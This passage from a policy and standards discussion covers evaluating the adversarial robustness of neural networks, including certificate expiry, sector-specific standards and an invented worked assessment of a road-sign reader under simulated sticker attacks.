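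Using a lower bound gives a manufacturer with a good product a reason to pay for more test images, because a small test gives a wide interval and makes the standard harder to pass.

### Expiry and retesting

Because attacks improve, the certificate should expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the product or its use changes, or if someone publishes an attack that works on similar products.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a re-evaluation repeats the original tests and records how the network and its domain have changed. Repeating the tests makes sense for fog, because it shows whether performance has dropped, but it is nearly useless for attacks. The same attack on the same network will give about the same result, even if other attacks have become much better. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading for "life cycle triggers", which could cover new attacks.

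For Common Criteria evaluations, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security advises evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final report. Applying the same rule to neural networks would mean checking about 75 new papers a month, based on the count in BSI's proposal. Evaluators could manage that only by filtering the papers, for example by attack potential.

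### General rules, sector lists and a shared repository

One committee could not write all these details for every product. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards. A general standard would set the terminology, principles and minimum evidence. Standards for each sector would list the relevant perturbations, with their causes and possible remedies.

The lists would depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A list for hospital scanners might include different machines, patient sizes and radiation doses, while one for text might include typing errors and changes of style.

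The European standards bodies would maintain the repository of recommended methods, benchmarks and known limitations. It would also point to suitable regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can test a system under realistic conditions. Laboratories that have to use the strongest suitable attacks known on the day of the test would have a current list to start from.

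One objection to separate rules for each sector is that they would fragment the system. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. *Lost in Vagueness* replies that sector standards do not cause fragmentation if they all build on the same general standard.

The reply works for terminology and basic procedure, which every sector would share. It doesn't help the maker of a camera for both cars and warehouse robots, who might have to pay for two sets of tests. Sectors without an active committee could also wait years for their lists. Despite these drawbacks, the layered approach still seems the better choice for robustness, because a single list of perturbations for scanners, cameras and text would be either too long to use or too vague to test.

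### An assessment of a road-sign reader

The following assessment is invented. It concerns a network that reads road signs and displays the speed limit to a driver, who can still see the sign.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and use | Version 3.1, including its image filter, for daytime driving |
| Natural change | Separate test: 96% correct in clear weather, 88% in real fog |
| Attacker | Wants any wrong reading, knows the full design, and can place one sticker on up to 5% of the sign |
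| Data | 2,000 photographs of different signs, sampled at random from test drives, with no signs from the training data; the manufacturer has not seen them |
| Attacks | Gradient-based, score-based, label-only and transfer attacks, all adapted to the product by an independent laboratory |
| Convergence | Doubling the number of steps broke no further images |
| Larger budgets | 610 images survived stickers covering 10% of the sign, 95 survived at 20%, and none at 40% |
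| Threshold | The lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 55%, as the authority decided before the test |
| Result | 1,920 images correct without a sticker; 1,240 correct under every attack |
| Expiry | After one year, or earlier if the product changes or a stronger attack appears |

The measured robust accuracy is 1,240 ÷ 2,000, or 62%. The attacks succeeded on 680 of the 1,920 signs the network had classified correctly, a success rate of about 35%. After the gradient-based attack, the network still classified 1,262 images correctly, but the other attacks succeeded on 22 of those. Attacks that use less information should rarely succeed where the gradient-based attack fails, so the laboratory should find out why it failed on these 22 images.

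The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 64%, so the product passes. The interval accounts for random variation in which 2,000 photographs were drawn, but not for the possibility of a better attack. If someone found an attack that broke another 100 images, the figure would fall to 57%, outside the interval.

True robust accuracy against these simulated stickers is unlikely to exceed 64%, the upper end of the interval, because an attack can overstate robustness but not understate it. The lower end applies only to the attacks that the laboratory tried.

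The evidence would license this claim:

> In October 2026, an independent laboratory tested version 3.1 of this sign reader on 2,000 photographs of different road signs, taken in daytime traffic. The laboratory knew the full design and searched for simulated stickers, covering up to 5% of each sign, that would cause misreadings. The sign reader read 62% of the signs correctly under every attack the laboratory tried (95% interval for the choice of photographs: 60% to 64%). A stronger attack could lower this figure by an unknown amount. The result does not cover larger stickers or other forms of tampering. The result expires in October 2027, or earlier if the product changes or a stronger attack appears.

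The claim refers to simulated stickers because printed ones may work less well as the light and viewing angle change. The manufacturer could not shorten it to "resists sticker attacks on at least 60% of signs", because that would cover every possible sticker of the permitted size and would need certified bounds for such stickers.
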